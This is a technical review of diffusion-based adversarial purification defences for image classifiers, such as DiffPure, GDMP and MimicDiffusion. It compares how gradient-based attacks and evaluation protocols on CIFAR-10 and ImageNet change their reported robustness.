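# Guided and adversarially trained diffusion purification after DiffPure

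## How diffusion purification works and how its robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. With images, the change is usually too small to notice. Researchers limit its size with a perturbation budget, written ε. The usual test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range (an ℓ∞ bound, because it caps the largest single change). An ordinary network labels about 95% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, but almost none under an attack of this size. Evaluating a defence therefore requires both its clean accuracy, the share of images classified correctly without an attack, and its robust accuracy, the share classified correctly under a stated attack.

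The established defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the classifier on them. This works, but it requires retraining the classifier and tends to protect only against the kind of attack used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks that had 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack but 4.8% under an attack that distorts the image geometrically.

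Adversarial purification uses a generative model, called the purifier, to remove adversarial changes from an input before it reaches the classifier, which is left unmodified. Before DiffPure, purifiers used other kinds of generative model and mostly did worse than adversarial training. DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, used a diffusion model and reported better robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained networks of its day, without retraining. Most later diffusion purifiers are variations on it.

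### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to undo noise: given a noisy image and the noise level, its network predicts the noise. DiffPure takes such a model off the shelf and runs it for a small part of its usual range. First it adds noise to the incoming image x, all at once:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is random Gaussian noise, not the perturbation budget, which papers in this area also write as ε. The number ᾱ_t is the product of the factors α_i = 1−β_i up to step t, where β_i sets how much noise step i adds. It shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the number of forward steps t grows.

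DiffPure's standard setting on CIFAR-10 uses 100 of 1,000 possible forward steps. With the common schedule, in which β rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, ᾱ_t is then about 0.90. The image keeps roughly 95% of its amplitude and gains noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. An 8/255 perturbation is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise meant to mask it is about five times larger.

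The reverse process then removes the noise one step at a time:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) + σ_t · z

The network's noise prediction is ε_θ. Each step subtracts a fraction of it, rescales the image and adds a little fresh noise z. After the last step the result goes to the classifier. (Nie and colleagues write the process in continuous time, as a stochastic differential equation, but at this number of steps the difference is negligible.)

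Nie and colleagues support the idea with two theorems. The first shows that the distributions of noised adversarial and noised clean images can only move closer together as noise accumulates, which is a reason to add more noise. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original, and two of the three terms in that bound grow with the amount of noise, which is a reason to limit it. There must be enough forward steps to remove the perturbation, but not so many that they also remove the content that identifies the object and the model fills in something else.

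Even a small change in the number of forward steps shows the trade-off. Going from 75 to 100 steps lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised its robust accuracy under a weak attack from 77.43% to 81.40%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the number from 30 to 300 under a stronger attack. Clean accuracy fell throughout this range, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

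### What the attacker differentiates

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of the classifier's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, clips the total change to the perturbation budget, and repeats, often 100 or 200 times. AutoAttack, the standard benchmark for adversarially trained networks, combines four attacks, including PGD variants that set their step size automatically.

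Robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound. If the gradient is wrong, the attack's steps do not raise the loss of the real defence, so the attack fails and the image is counted as robust. The score then reflects the attack's poor search directions. Its reliability therefore depends on what the evaluator computed the gradient through.

A purifier-blind attack targets the classifier alone. The attacker does not know that a purifier exists, and purifiers handle such attacks easily. In an adaptive white-box attack, the attacker knows every part of the defence and designs the attack for it. All the scores below assume this second kind of attacker. Such attacks are difficult to run on DiffPure in practice because the reverse process calls a large network about a hundred times. Ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every call, which takes more memory than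 a single graphics card has. Evaluators have worked around this limit in several ways.

BPDA runs the real purifier in the forward pass but replaces it with a simple function, usually the identity, in the backward pass. With the identity, the gradient at the purified image is used as the gradient at the original. This is a poor approximation when purification takes a hundred denoising steps, because they greatly change how the output responds to the input.

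Nie and colleagues chose the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards alongside the first. Memory use stays constant, and the gradient is exact in theory. In practice, its accuracy depends on the numerical solver, and errors build up along the path.

A surrogate gradient is computed through a shortened version of the purification process. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, longer steps, so Lee and Kim backpropagated directly through a handful of denoising steps, often five. This gives the exact gradient of a slightly different purifier. They then tested the resulting images on the full defence.

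The full gradient is backpropagated through every step of the actual defence. Checkpointing makes this feasible by saving memory. It stores only the image after each step, then recomputes that step's intermediate values when the backward pass reaches it. In one measurement, this roughly doubled the running time.

DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so the gradient changes each time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several runs, typically 10 or 20. Evaluators combine EOT with any of the gradients above.

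*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which also proposes its own defence, lists DiffPure's CIFAR-10 scores under successive attacks in one column: 81.40% under BPDA, 71.29% in the original evaluation, 51.13% with Lee and Kim's surrogate, and 45.83% with the paper's own attack, which used full gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples. The downward trend is right, but the column mixes classifiers without naming them. The 81.40% was measured on WideResNet-28-10, and the next two scores on the larger WideResNet-70-16. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) allow a cleaner comparison in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, where they attack DiffPure with full gradients on the smaller network.

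| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Evaluators | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | BPDA+EOT | Nie and colleagues | 81.40% | – |
| Adjoint | AutoAttack+EOT | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Surrogate | PGD+EOT | Lee and Kim | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Full | PGD+EOT | Du and colleagues | 43.53% | – |

Even in this comparison the attack changes along with the gradient, so comparisons that change only the gradient are more informative. When Lee and Kim ran PGD with EOT on the smaller network, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Du and colleagues attacked the same 510 images with BPDA and with full gradients, and got 80.39% and 43.53%, respectively. The choice of attack also matters, since AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left DiffPure at 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than PGD with the same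 type of gradient. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for these defences, using full gradients where memory allows and surrogate gradients otherwise.

The last step, from surrogate to full gradients, looks small. The three-point difference is within sampling error for about 500 images, and the two teams used different samples. Li and colleagues also found that doubling the EOT samples or PGD steps changed the score by less than it varied between repeated runs. By 2024, DiffPure's robust accuracy seemed to have settled in the mid-forties.

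### One random run is a weak test

All the figures so far come from purifying each finished adversarial image once and checking the label. One check is enough for a deterministic classifier, but DiffPure is random and may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose an adversarial image fools the defence on one run in five. A single check will usually record it as correctly classified, yet an attacker who submits it ten times has about an 89% chance of fooling the defence at least once.

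In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues attacked DiffPure and purified each attacked image ten times. For 46.3% of the images, purification failed in some runs and succeeded in others. Checking each image only once overstated robustness against an attacker who can submit it ten times by 17.9 percentage points.

They proposed scoring worst-case robustness instead, where an image counts as correctly classified only if all N random purifications (usually 10) lead to the right label. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy with WideResNet-70-16 to 42.54% averaged over individual runs and to 22.66% in the worst case. Even without an attack, DiffPure's worst-case score was 76.56%, because nearly a quarter of clean images fail at least once in ten tries. Measuring the drop to 22.66% from the 91% of a single run, rather than from 76.56%, would therefore exaggerate the attack's effect.

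The defender can also purify each image several times and return the most frequent label. Majority-vote robustness is the share of images labelled correctly this way. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) introduced it for diffusion purifiers in *DiffBreak* to replace single-run evaluation, which they regard as unsound for any defence this random. Using AutoAttack with full gradients and ten purifications per image, they measured DiffPure's robustness at 17.19% in the worst case and 39.45% by majority vote, on WideResNet-70-16 and 256 images. (The clean accuracy of 89.06% they report beside the worst-case figure can hardly be a ten-run score if the 76.56% in *DiffHammer* is right.) Voting therefore helps, but it takes ten times the computation and still leaves DiffPure wrong on most attacked images.

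Majority voting helps much less once the attacker drops the ℓ∞ bound. Kassis and colleagues built a second attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes across many neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of perceived similarity. Purification noise does not easily remove these changes. Majority-vote accuracy on the same network fell to 3.13%, even with 128 purifications per vote. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because the threat model is different.

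### Do attacks on purifiers need special losses?

Researchers have also disagreed about how to build the attack. DiffAttack, which Kang, Song and Li published in 2023, backpropagates through the denoising chain in segments to save memory, and adds a loss that pushes the intermediate images off their normal path. In DiffHammer, Wang and colleagues object to averaging gradients over all the random runs. They argue that the runs fall into a large group that a single perturbation can defeat and a remainder that would need other perturbations. Averaging over both pulls the attack in conflicting directions, which they call a gradient dilemma. They prove that when the best perturbations for two groups lie far enough apart, an attack on the average does worse than an attack on either group alone. Their method estimates how likely each sampled run is to belong to the vulnerable group and weights its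 gradient accordingly. It reduced DiffPure's worst-case robustness to 22.66%, compared with 31.05% for PGD with plain averaging.

Kassis and colleagues argue that there is no fixed set of stubborn runs to avoid, because the gradient of the expected error passes through the diffusion model and changes what it produces. A correct gradient therefore moves the whole distribution of outputs. The researchers attribute the apparent need for special losses to faulty code. The faults they list include time steps that differ by rounding error between the forward and backward passes, too few EOT samples, and, in *DiffHammer*'s code, a wrongly implemented surrogate where the paper reports full gradients. When they rebuilt all three attacks on their own gradient module, DiffPure's robust accuracy by majority vote was 39.45% under both plain AutoAttack and DiffAttack and 38.28% under DiffHammer, a difference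 of three images.

That is good evidence about majority voting. The worst-case results from the same experiment are less clear, with scores of 17.19% for the plain attack and 10.16% for DiffHammer. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences in this range to chance, but seven points is 18 of the 256 images, and the gap is nearly as wide as the 8.4 points in the original paper. Concentrating on the runs that break most easily should help more when one failure is enough than when the attacker has to win a majority, so DiffHammer may well be useful in that narrower case. Against the guided defence GDMP, it did clearly worse than the plain attack by majority vote, which is evidence against it as a general method. Correct gradients seem to matter much more than the choice of loss, and nobody in the dispute defends the original 71%.

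Most of the 31-point advantage that randomness gave DiffPure in its original evaluation seems to have come from randomness interfering with the attack. In that evaluation, DiffPure scored 39.86% under AutoAttack with a deterministic reverse process and 70.64% with a random one. When Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using full gradients, the deterministic process scored 41.21% and the random one 45.83%.

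### Re-evaluations in 2026

Du and colleagues make the opposite objection to the worst-case protocol. They argue that stopping at the first random run that fails can overstate an attack, since the same image might survive most later runs. They treat the defence as a classifier that averages over infinitely many purifications, and approximate it with 50. On that measure, DiffPure's robust accuracy is 41.76%, close to the majority-vote figure in *DiffBreak* despite a different network, attack and set of images. They also used this measure to re-score adversarial images made with DiffAttack's code, and found a robust accuracy of 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% reported in *DiffAttack*.

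The right protocol depends on who is attacking. Averaging suits a defender who can purify each image many times, while worst-case evaluation suits a service that purifies once and lets people try again. A login system can lock an account after ten attempts, but Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam filter usually has no such limit.

An attacker may not need access to the purifier in use. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed adversarial images through one fast diffusion purifier and fed them unchanged to others, including DiffPure. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual size, the images fooled the target defences 80.4% of the time on average, though all the defences used the same classifier.

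Researchers have only partly adopted stronger evaluations. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that recent studies compute full gradients through checkpointing and prefer PGD and EOT to AutoAttack. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes another purifier, still bases its white-box comparisons on BPDA, under which DiffPure appears to have 80% robust accuracy.

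## Guidance towards the input image: GDMP

In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried to ease DiffPure's trade-off between removing the perturbation and preserving the image. Their purifier, GDMP, runs several short purification rounds instead of one long one, and it adds guidance, an extra term in each denoising step that pulls the image back towards the input. Evaluators usually test the two changes together, but their effects on robustness differ considerably, and most of the harm to robustness seems to come from guidance.

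### How a guided step works

Each round works like DiffPure with fewer steps. GDMP's main CIFAR-10 configuration runs four rounds, each of which takes the previous round's output, adds noise over 36 forward steps and removes it in 36 denoising steps. The added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.13 on the −1 to 1 pixel scale. This is twice the size of an 8/255 perturbation, compared with five times in DiffPure, so a single round may well leave part of the perturbation in place. Wang and colleagues argue that later rounds can remove what earlier ones missed, and in their tests several short rounds worked better than one long one.

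However, the diffusion model adds a little detail of its own in each round, so the image drifts away from the original and accuracy eventually falls. Guidance is meant to limit this drift.

The method adapts classifier guidance, a technique from image generation in which a classifier's gradient steers the denoising towards a chosen class. DiffPure's denoising step amounts to drawing x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance Σ. To take account of the attacked image x_adv, Bayes' rule multiplies this Gaussian by p(x_adv | x_t), roughly the probability that the current noisy image will end up close to x_adv. That probability has no known formula, so Wang and colleagues chose a heuristic one:

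p(x_adv | x_t) ∝ exp( −s · D(x_t, x_adv,t) )

Here x_adv,t is the attacked image with t steps of noise added, so that D measures the distance between two images at the same noise level, and s sets the strength of the pull. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns this factor into a shift of the mean:

x_{t−1} ~ N( μ − sΣ∇D(x_t, x_adv,t), Σ )

For D they tried squared error, which compares the images pixel by pixel, and the negative of structural similarity (SSIM), an index that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to x_t − x_adv,t, so each step moves every pixel a small fraction of the way towards the noised input.

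GDMP steers towards the attacked image, x_adv, because the purifier never sees the clean one. The attacked image is the best substitute it has, since no pixel differs from the original by more than 8/255. An image close to x_adv is therefore also close to the clean original, at least when all pixel errors count equally. They do not count equally to a classifier, because the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on the label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk that overly strong guidance will carry the perturbation into the purified image.

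### The guidance scale

To limit that risk, they vary the strength with the noise level:

s_t = 3√(1−ᾱ_t) · a / (γ√ᾱ_t)

The term 3√(1−ᾱ_t) is three standard deviations of the added noise, which covers nearly every draw, and γ√ᾱ_t is the largest perturbation that can remain in the noised input, where γ is the perturbation budget. Guidance is thus strong while the noise is much larger than the perturbation, and weak towards the end, when the noise would no longer hide it. The developer tunes the constant a by hand, since it depends on the image resolution and the choice of D.

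For pixels between −1 and 1, a budget of 8/255 becomes γ ≈ 0.0627. With the standard linear noise schedule, ᾱ_t is about 0.984 at step 36, which gives s ≈ 6.1a. At step 1, ᾱ_t is 0.9999 and s ≈ 0.48a. (The schedule formula in the paper omits a term and, as printed, would make s zero at step 1.) The actual shift is also multiplied by the variance Σ, which shrinks too. If Σ equals β_t, a common choice, the pull is about a hundred times weaker at the last step (step 1) than at the first (step 36).

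This reasoning may understate the risk because it compares the perturbation with the noise one step at a time. If every step draws fresh noise for x_adv,t, the noise in the guidance terms partly averages out over the 36 steps. The perturbation is the same at every step, so its small contributions add up.

### What the original tests showed

GDMP's headline result, 90.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, comes from an attack computed without the purifier. Wang and colleagues ran PGD on a WideResNet-28-10 alone, which reduced its accuracy from 95.10% to zero, and then purified the attacked images with four rounds of 36 steps. Accuracy was 88.74% without guidance, 90.06% with squared-error guidance and 90.10% with SSIM guidance. A gain of 1.3 or 1.4 points on the full test set is probably real, but it may not carry over to adaptive attacks.

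For the adaptive test, they switched to two rounds of 50 steps and attacked with BPDA and EOT. Accuracy was 79.83% after 40 attack iterations and 79.57% after 100, about ten points better than an earlier purifier under the same kind of attack. Accuracy was 87.44% under an attack that estimated gradients from 1,280 queries. These results don't include GDMP without guidance, so the original evidence that guidance helps comes only from the test in which the attacker didn't know about the purifier.

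The ImageNet results follow the same pattern. Under a PGD attack at 4/255 computed without the purifier, a ResNet-152 kept 70.94% accuracy, compared with 73.71% on clean images. Under BPDA at 16/255, it kept 68.8% on a sample of 5,000 images. Such a small loss under such a large perturbation is a reason to doubt the attack's strength.

### Turning guidance on and off

Lee and Kim ran the missing comparison, keeping GDMP's four rounds of 36 steps and changing only the guidance. They attacked each version with BPDA and with PGD+EOT. The PGD+EOT attack used surrogate gradients through all four rounds, with six denoising steps per round instead of 36. The scores are means over five runs on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

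| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The clean accuracies show that guidance keeps more of the image. Under the stronger attack, though, guidance with squared error lowers robust accuracy by 14 points, and guidance with SSIM lowers it by almost 32. Under BPDA, all three versions are within two points of each other, so an unguided row in the original BPDA table would probably not have revealed the problem.

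The experiment does not show that SSIM is inherently worse than squared error. The two measures have different units and separately tuned constants, so SSIM may have guided samples more strongly towards the input image, as its higher clean accuracy suggests. Sweeping the constant a for each measure would settle this and show whether any setting improves clean accuracy without losing robustness.

Guidance also does not explain the whole gap between GDMP and DiffPure. In Lee and Kim's tests on the same classifier, DiffPure scored 46.84%, so GDMP was 8 points behind even without guidance, probably because it adds little noise in each round.

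### Why guidance can help the attacker

The scores suggest a simple explanation, though these experiments did not measure it directly. A purifier with very strong guidance would return its input almost unchanged, so the defence would behave like the bare classifier, with about 95% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. Each step up in Lee and Kim's table brings the scores closer to those values, and the SSIM version comes close to them, with 93.75% clean accuracy and 6.88% robust accuracy.

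Guidance also gives the attacker a more direct route to the output, because it uses the input again at every denoising step. Without guidance, the input affects the output only through the noised image at the start of each round, and the denoising steps then transform whatever signal is left. An attacker who differentiates through the extra paths can look for a perturbation that the guidance will restore.

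This would also explain why guidance looked useful in the purifier-blind test. Purifiers easily remove perturbations made without knowledge of them, so keeping part of such a perturbation does little harm, while keeping more of the image helps the classifier. An adaptive attack selects perturbations that survive purification, so keeping them does more harm.

Kassis and colleagues found that attack code can easily miss the extra gradient paths that guidance creates. Standard checkpointing follows the gradient through the chain of denoised images but not through the copy of the input that guides each step. The guidance term is also itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which automatic differentiation software discards by default. They added the missing path and the second derivatives to their gradient module, which also records the random noise used in the guidance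 so that the backward pass reuses the same values.

Kassis and colleagues report that, on one CIFAR-10 image, leaving out the guidance terms changed the gradient by more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient at 36 steps. The error can hardly have been that large in every earlier attack. They state that all previous work omitted these terms, yet Lee and Kim's attack had already reduced GDMP to 24.06%, which would be hard to do with a meaningless gradient. Either Lee and Kim's simpler backpropagation captured some of the guidance, or the omission usually matters less than it did for that image. If Lee and Kim's attack did miss part of the guidance gradient, it was weaker against the guided versions than against the unguided one, and guidance reduces robustness by more than their table shows.

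### Conflicting re-evaluations

Later evaluators disagree about how GDMP compares with DiffPure. The table lists their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. GDMP used squared-error guidance in the tests by Lee and Kim and by Kassis and colleagues. *DiffHammer* and GDMP come from different teams, although both have a first author named Wang.

| Evaluators | Measure | Classifier | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
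| Lee and Kim | One run | WideResNet-28-10 | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One run | WideResNet-28-10 | 48.05% | 19.53% |
| Wang and colleagues (*DiffHammer*) | Average of ten runs | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.54% | 41.64% |
| Wang and colleagues (*DiffHammer*) | Worst of ten runs | WideResNet-70-16 | 22.66% | 27.54% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Worst of ten runs | WideResNet-70-16 | 17.19% | 7.03% |
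| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten runs | WideResNet-70-16 | 39.45% | 16.80% |

In *ADBM*, Li and colleagues also found a wide gap, with 22.07% for GDMP and 42.2% for DiffPure. Only *DiffHammer* reports the two defences as level on average, with GDMP ahead in the worst case.

One possible explanation is that *DiffHammer* tested GDMP with little or no guidance. Its appendix gives the guided update and specifies four rounds of 36 forward steps, but doesn't give a value for the scale s. The average of 41.64% is about what one would expect from unguided GDMP, given Lee and Kim's 38.44% on a smaller classifier. The clean accuracy of 93.26% suggests that guidance was used, since Lee and Kim's unguided version reached only 87.70%. But this is weak evidence, because the GDMP paper reports 93.5% both with and without guidance.

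The other possible explanation for *DiffHammer*'s near-tie is faulty gradients. Kassis and colleagues found that the surrogate in its code backpropagates in coarser steps than the denoising uses, so the gradients do not match the images they are applied to. In their rebuilt version of the attack, with guidance on, GDMP's worst-case robustness was 7.81% instead of 27.54%, which put it below DiffPure's 10.16% and reversed the order of the two defences. But the rebuilt attack may also have faced stronger guidance, so neither this result nor the rest of the published material settles which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the near-tie is poor evidence that guidance is harmless.

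*DiffBreak* appears to swap two of *DiffHammer*'s results. *DiffHammer* reports a worst-case robustness under plain PGD of 31.05% for DiffPure and 36.91% for GDMP. *DiffBreak* lists the two figures the other way round, which makes GDMP look like the weaker defence in a test where it did better.

GDMP's disadvantage nearly disappeared on ImageNet when Kassis and colleagues tested it at 4/255 with a DeiT-S classifier. DiffPure scored 21.09% and GDMP 20.70% in the worst case, and both scored about 33% by majority vote. GDMP used SSIM guidance in this test but ran a single round of 45 long steps, equivalent to about 180 ordinary ones, compared with 150 for DiffPure. The much heavier noise may have offset the guidance, or the guidance may have been weaker. Guidance brought no visible benefit either, since GDMP's clean accuracy was slightly lower than DiffPure's.

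### Repeated rounds and gradual noise

Repeated rounds have a better record than guidance. Lee and Kim tested different numbers of rounds, each with 100 forward steps and no guidance. They used attacks that modelled different numbers of rounds and reported the lowest score. Robust accuracy rose with each added round while clean accuracy fell. On ImageNet, with 200 forward steps per round, a second round raised robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00% and lowered clean accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%.

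The attacks became harder to run well with more purification rounds. Against one or two rounds, the best attack modelled every round. Against three, modelling only two worked better than modelling all three, and against five, modelling only three worked better. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from worse gradients through longer chains.

Lee and Kim then searched for the best sequence of rounds and found that starting with little noise helps. Their gradual noise schedule for CIFAR-10 has eight rounds: four of 30 forward steps, two of 50 and two of 125. They run the whole sequence ten times and combine the predictions. On WideResNet-28-10, the schedule reached 55.82% robust accuracy under PGD+EOT, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure, at almost the same clean accuracy (90.16% and 90.07%). On the larger WideResNet-70-16, the lead was smaller, 56.88% to 51.13%. The best adversarially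 trained network in the same comparison scored 66.01% on the smaller architecture, about ten points above the improved purifier.

The nine-point lead over DiffPure is uncertain because the two defences faced attacks of different quality. One pass of the gradual schedule takes 470 denoising steps. In the strongest attack that Lee and Kim found, they modelled it with seven steps, using one for a 30-step round, one for a 50-step round and five for a 125-step round. For DiffPure, they modelled 100 denoising steps with 20. Modelling a defence with too few steps can considerably inflate its score. When Lee and Kim cut the attack on DiffPure from 20 steps to four, its apparent robust accuracy rose from 46.84% to 62.93%, well above the gradual schedule's score.

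Lee and Kim provide some evidence on the other side. They tried six surrogates against the gradual schedule, and doubling the number of denoising steps in the last modelled round did not strengthen the attack (56.13% instead of 55.82%). But even the most detailed surrogate had only 20 denoising steps, compared with the full 470.

Some of the gain probably also comes from extra noise, regardless of the order of the rounds. In a simpler setup with a single round, increasing the forward steps from 100 to 200 raised robust accuracy from 44.77% to 50.43%. Combining ten runs seems to matter less for robustness, since Lee and Kim found that it mainly improves clean accuracy.

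Neither *DiffHammer* nor *DiffBreak* tests the gradual schedule, and computing time is a plausible reason. Lee and Kim estimated that an attack through 30 network calls takes nearly ten days on one A100 graphics card. At the same rate, 470 calls would take about five months, not counting the extra time for checkpointing. With ten runs, the defense itself needs 4,700 network calls to classify each image, 47 times as many as DiffPure. Until someone attacks the schedule with full gradients, 55.82% is best read as an upper bound, and the advantage over DiffPure as plausible but unconfirmed.

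## Other forms of guidance: random starts, classifiers and likelihood

GDMP starts each round from a noised version of the attacked image and also uses the attacked image to guide every denoising step. Random-start purifiers begin with pure noise instead and use the input only as guidance. Classifier-guided purifiers keep the noised start but take their guidance from a classifier. Likelihood methods skip the denoising sequence and adjust the input directly to raise its likelihood under the diffusion model.

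### Starting from pure noise

Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, argue that a noised attacked image still carries traces of the perturbation, which can lead the denoising into regions where the classifier is weak. Their purifier therefore starts from pure Gaussian noise x_T. Each step uses GDMP's guided update with squared error as the distance and the same guidance scale up to a constant.

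On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier, Wu and colleagues report 91.40% clean accuracy and 89.62% robust accuracy against a PGD attack at 8/255, computed without knowledge of the purifier. They call their tests toy experiments and leave AutoAttack to future work. They also prove certified guarantees, but only for an unguided purifier.

The random start reached 91.89% robust accuracy, against 83.68% for a noised start. Both were tested against an ℓ2 attack with a radius of 8/255, which limits the total length of the change to the image. An ℓ∞ budget of the same size allows a change up to 55 times longer on a CIFAR-10 image. Because the attack was so small, the test probably measures mainly how well each version preserves the image.

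In another test, Wu and colleagues made the denoising deterministic, and accuracy fell from 91.41% to 10.03%, which is chance level for ten classes. They conclude that randomness protects against PGD, but their formulas suggest a simpler cause. The guidance term is multiplied by the step's variance Σ, which is zero in a deterministic sampler, so the guidance disappears and nothing connects the output to the input.

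The original tests include no adaptive attack on this purifier, and neither do the comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues in *DiffHammer*, so its claim to robustness remains unresolved.

### MimicDiffusion and the missing gradient

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *MimicDiffusion*, kept the random start and changed the distance. Their guidance compares the attacked image with the network's current estimate of the finished image:

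x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) / √ᾱ_t

With squared error, the gradient contains the difference x̂_0 − x_adv, so the perturbation enters every guided step. Song and colleagues instead use the Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences. Its gradient with respect to each pixel of the estimate is either +1 or −1. If the estimate differs from the clean pixel value by more than the perturbation budget, the clean and attacked images give the same sign, so the guidance is the same as the clean image would have provided. Song and colleagues call this the long-range case.

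In the short-range case, when the estimate is closer than that, the signs may differ. For this case they add a second term, which compares enlarged copies of the two images. A guided step takes the ordinary denoised image and adds

−R_t∇‖x̂_0 − x_adv‖₁ − R_t∇‖H(x̂_0) − H(x_adv)‖₁

where H enlarges an image fourfold by bicubic interpolation and R_t sets the strength. Both terms act only in the middle of the process, from 50% to 20% of the noise steps.

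The long-range argument is correct for a single step, but the distance is still smallest at the attacked image, so the guidance still leads there. The short-range argument is weaker. Song and colleagues describe the enlargement as a non-linear operation that moves the two images far enough apart to restore the long-range case, but bicubic interpolation is linear in the pixel values, so it carries the perturbation into the enlarged copy.

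On WideResNet-28-10, MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.67% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, less than a percentage point below its clean accuracy of 93.32%. Its robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT was 92.00%.

Kassis and colleagues attribute the AutoAttack result to a gap in the gradient code. With GDMP, code that ignores the guidance still follows the gradient back through the noised input, so it gets part of the answer. With a random start, the chain of images leads back to noise that has nothing to do with the input. The whole gradient then consists of the contributions that enter through guidance:

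∇_{x_adv} L = Σ_t ( ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_adv )ᵀ ∇_{x_{t−1}} L

Here L is the classifier's loss, and each derivative in brackets covers only the direct effect of the guidance at step t. The guidance is the only path from input to output, so an attack whose gradient code omits it has no valid direction to follow.

When Kassis and colleagues restored the path and ran AutoAttack with 128 EOT samples, majority-vote robustness over 128 purifications was 25.78% on WideResNet-28-10 and 27.73% on WideResNet-70-16. Worst-case robustness was 2.73% and 4.30%. The worst-case figures exaggerate the attack's success, because even a clean image that is misclassified in only 3% of runs has a 98% chance of being misclassified at least once in 128. The majority-vote scores avoid this problem and are enough to refute the original claim. Kassis and colleagues also say that MimicDiffusion does worse than the standard defences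 by majority vote. Their results support this for DiffPure, which scored 39.45%, but not for GDMP, which scored 16.80%.

The Manhattan distance may also have hidden the gradient. Its own gradient is a sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Taken literally, the published formulas would therefore give an attacker a zero gradient even with the guidance path in place. The new attack evidently found a usable direction, perhaps because the released code differs from the formulas. The original ablation also suggests hidden gradients. With both guidance terms active, replacing squared error with Manhattan distance raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points (91.03% to 91.30%) and robust accuracy by 32 points (57.07% to 89.10%). A real improvement in purification would be unlikely to raise robust accuracy so much while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged.

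### Steering with a classifier

Wu and colleagues decided against measuring distance with a neural network's features, because a white-box attacker could fool that network too. Classifier guidance carries the same risk, but its signal reflects the content relevant to the label. Its general form shifts the mean of each denoising step by sΣ∇log p(y | x_t), which makes the label y more probable.

*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) describes COUP, a defence that guides purification using the confidence of the classifier it protects. In a case study, the classifier's confidence in the true label keeps falling during denoising without guidance, but with guidance it rises quickly at the start and the image ends up correctly classified. However, the attack was designed against the unguided version rather than the guided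 one, and the study deliberately used images on which the unguided version failed.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, list COUP at 73.05% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, two points above DiffPure. On CIFAR-100, COUP is slightly below DiffPure, at 40.62% against 42.19%. Since AutoAttack is much weaker than PGD with EOT against these defences, a two-point lead is little evidence of robustness. Their PGD+EOT comparison leaves COUP out, so its accuracy under the stronger attack is unknown.

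Lin and colleagues object to ordinary guidance in general. It aims only to prevent the loss of information, they argue, and so it may preserve or even strengthen the perturbation. An ordinary classifier makes this worse, because under attack its gradient can steer the image towards the wrong class. Lee and Kim's experiments with GDMP support the first part of the argument, since adding guidance lowered robust accuracy there. (The comparison that Lin and colleagues present is less sound. It credits GDMP with 93.50% clean accuracy and 24.06% robust accuracy, but Lee and Kim measured only 89.96% clean accuracy for the version with that robust score.)

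Their own method, AGDM, takes its guidance from a separate classifier f_φ that they train to resist attacks. The diffusion model stays as it is. Purification starts from the noised input, as in DiffPure, and each step becomes

x_{t−1} ~ N( μ + sΣ[ ∇log p_φ(y | x_t) − ∇D(f_φ(x_adv), f_φ(x_t)) ], Σ )

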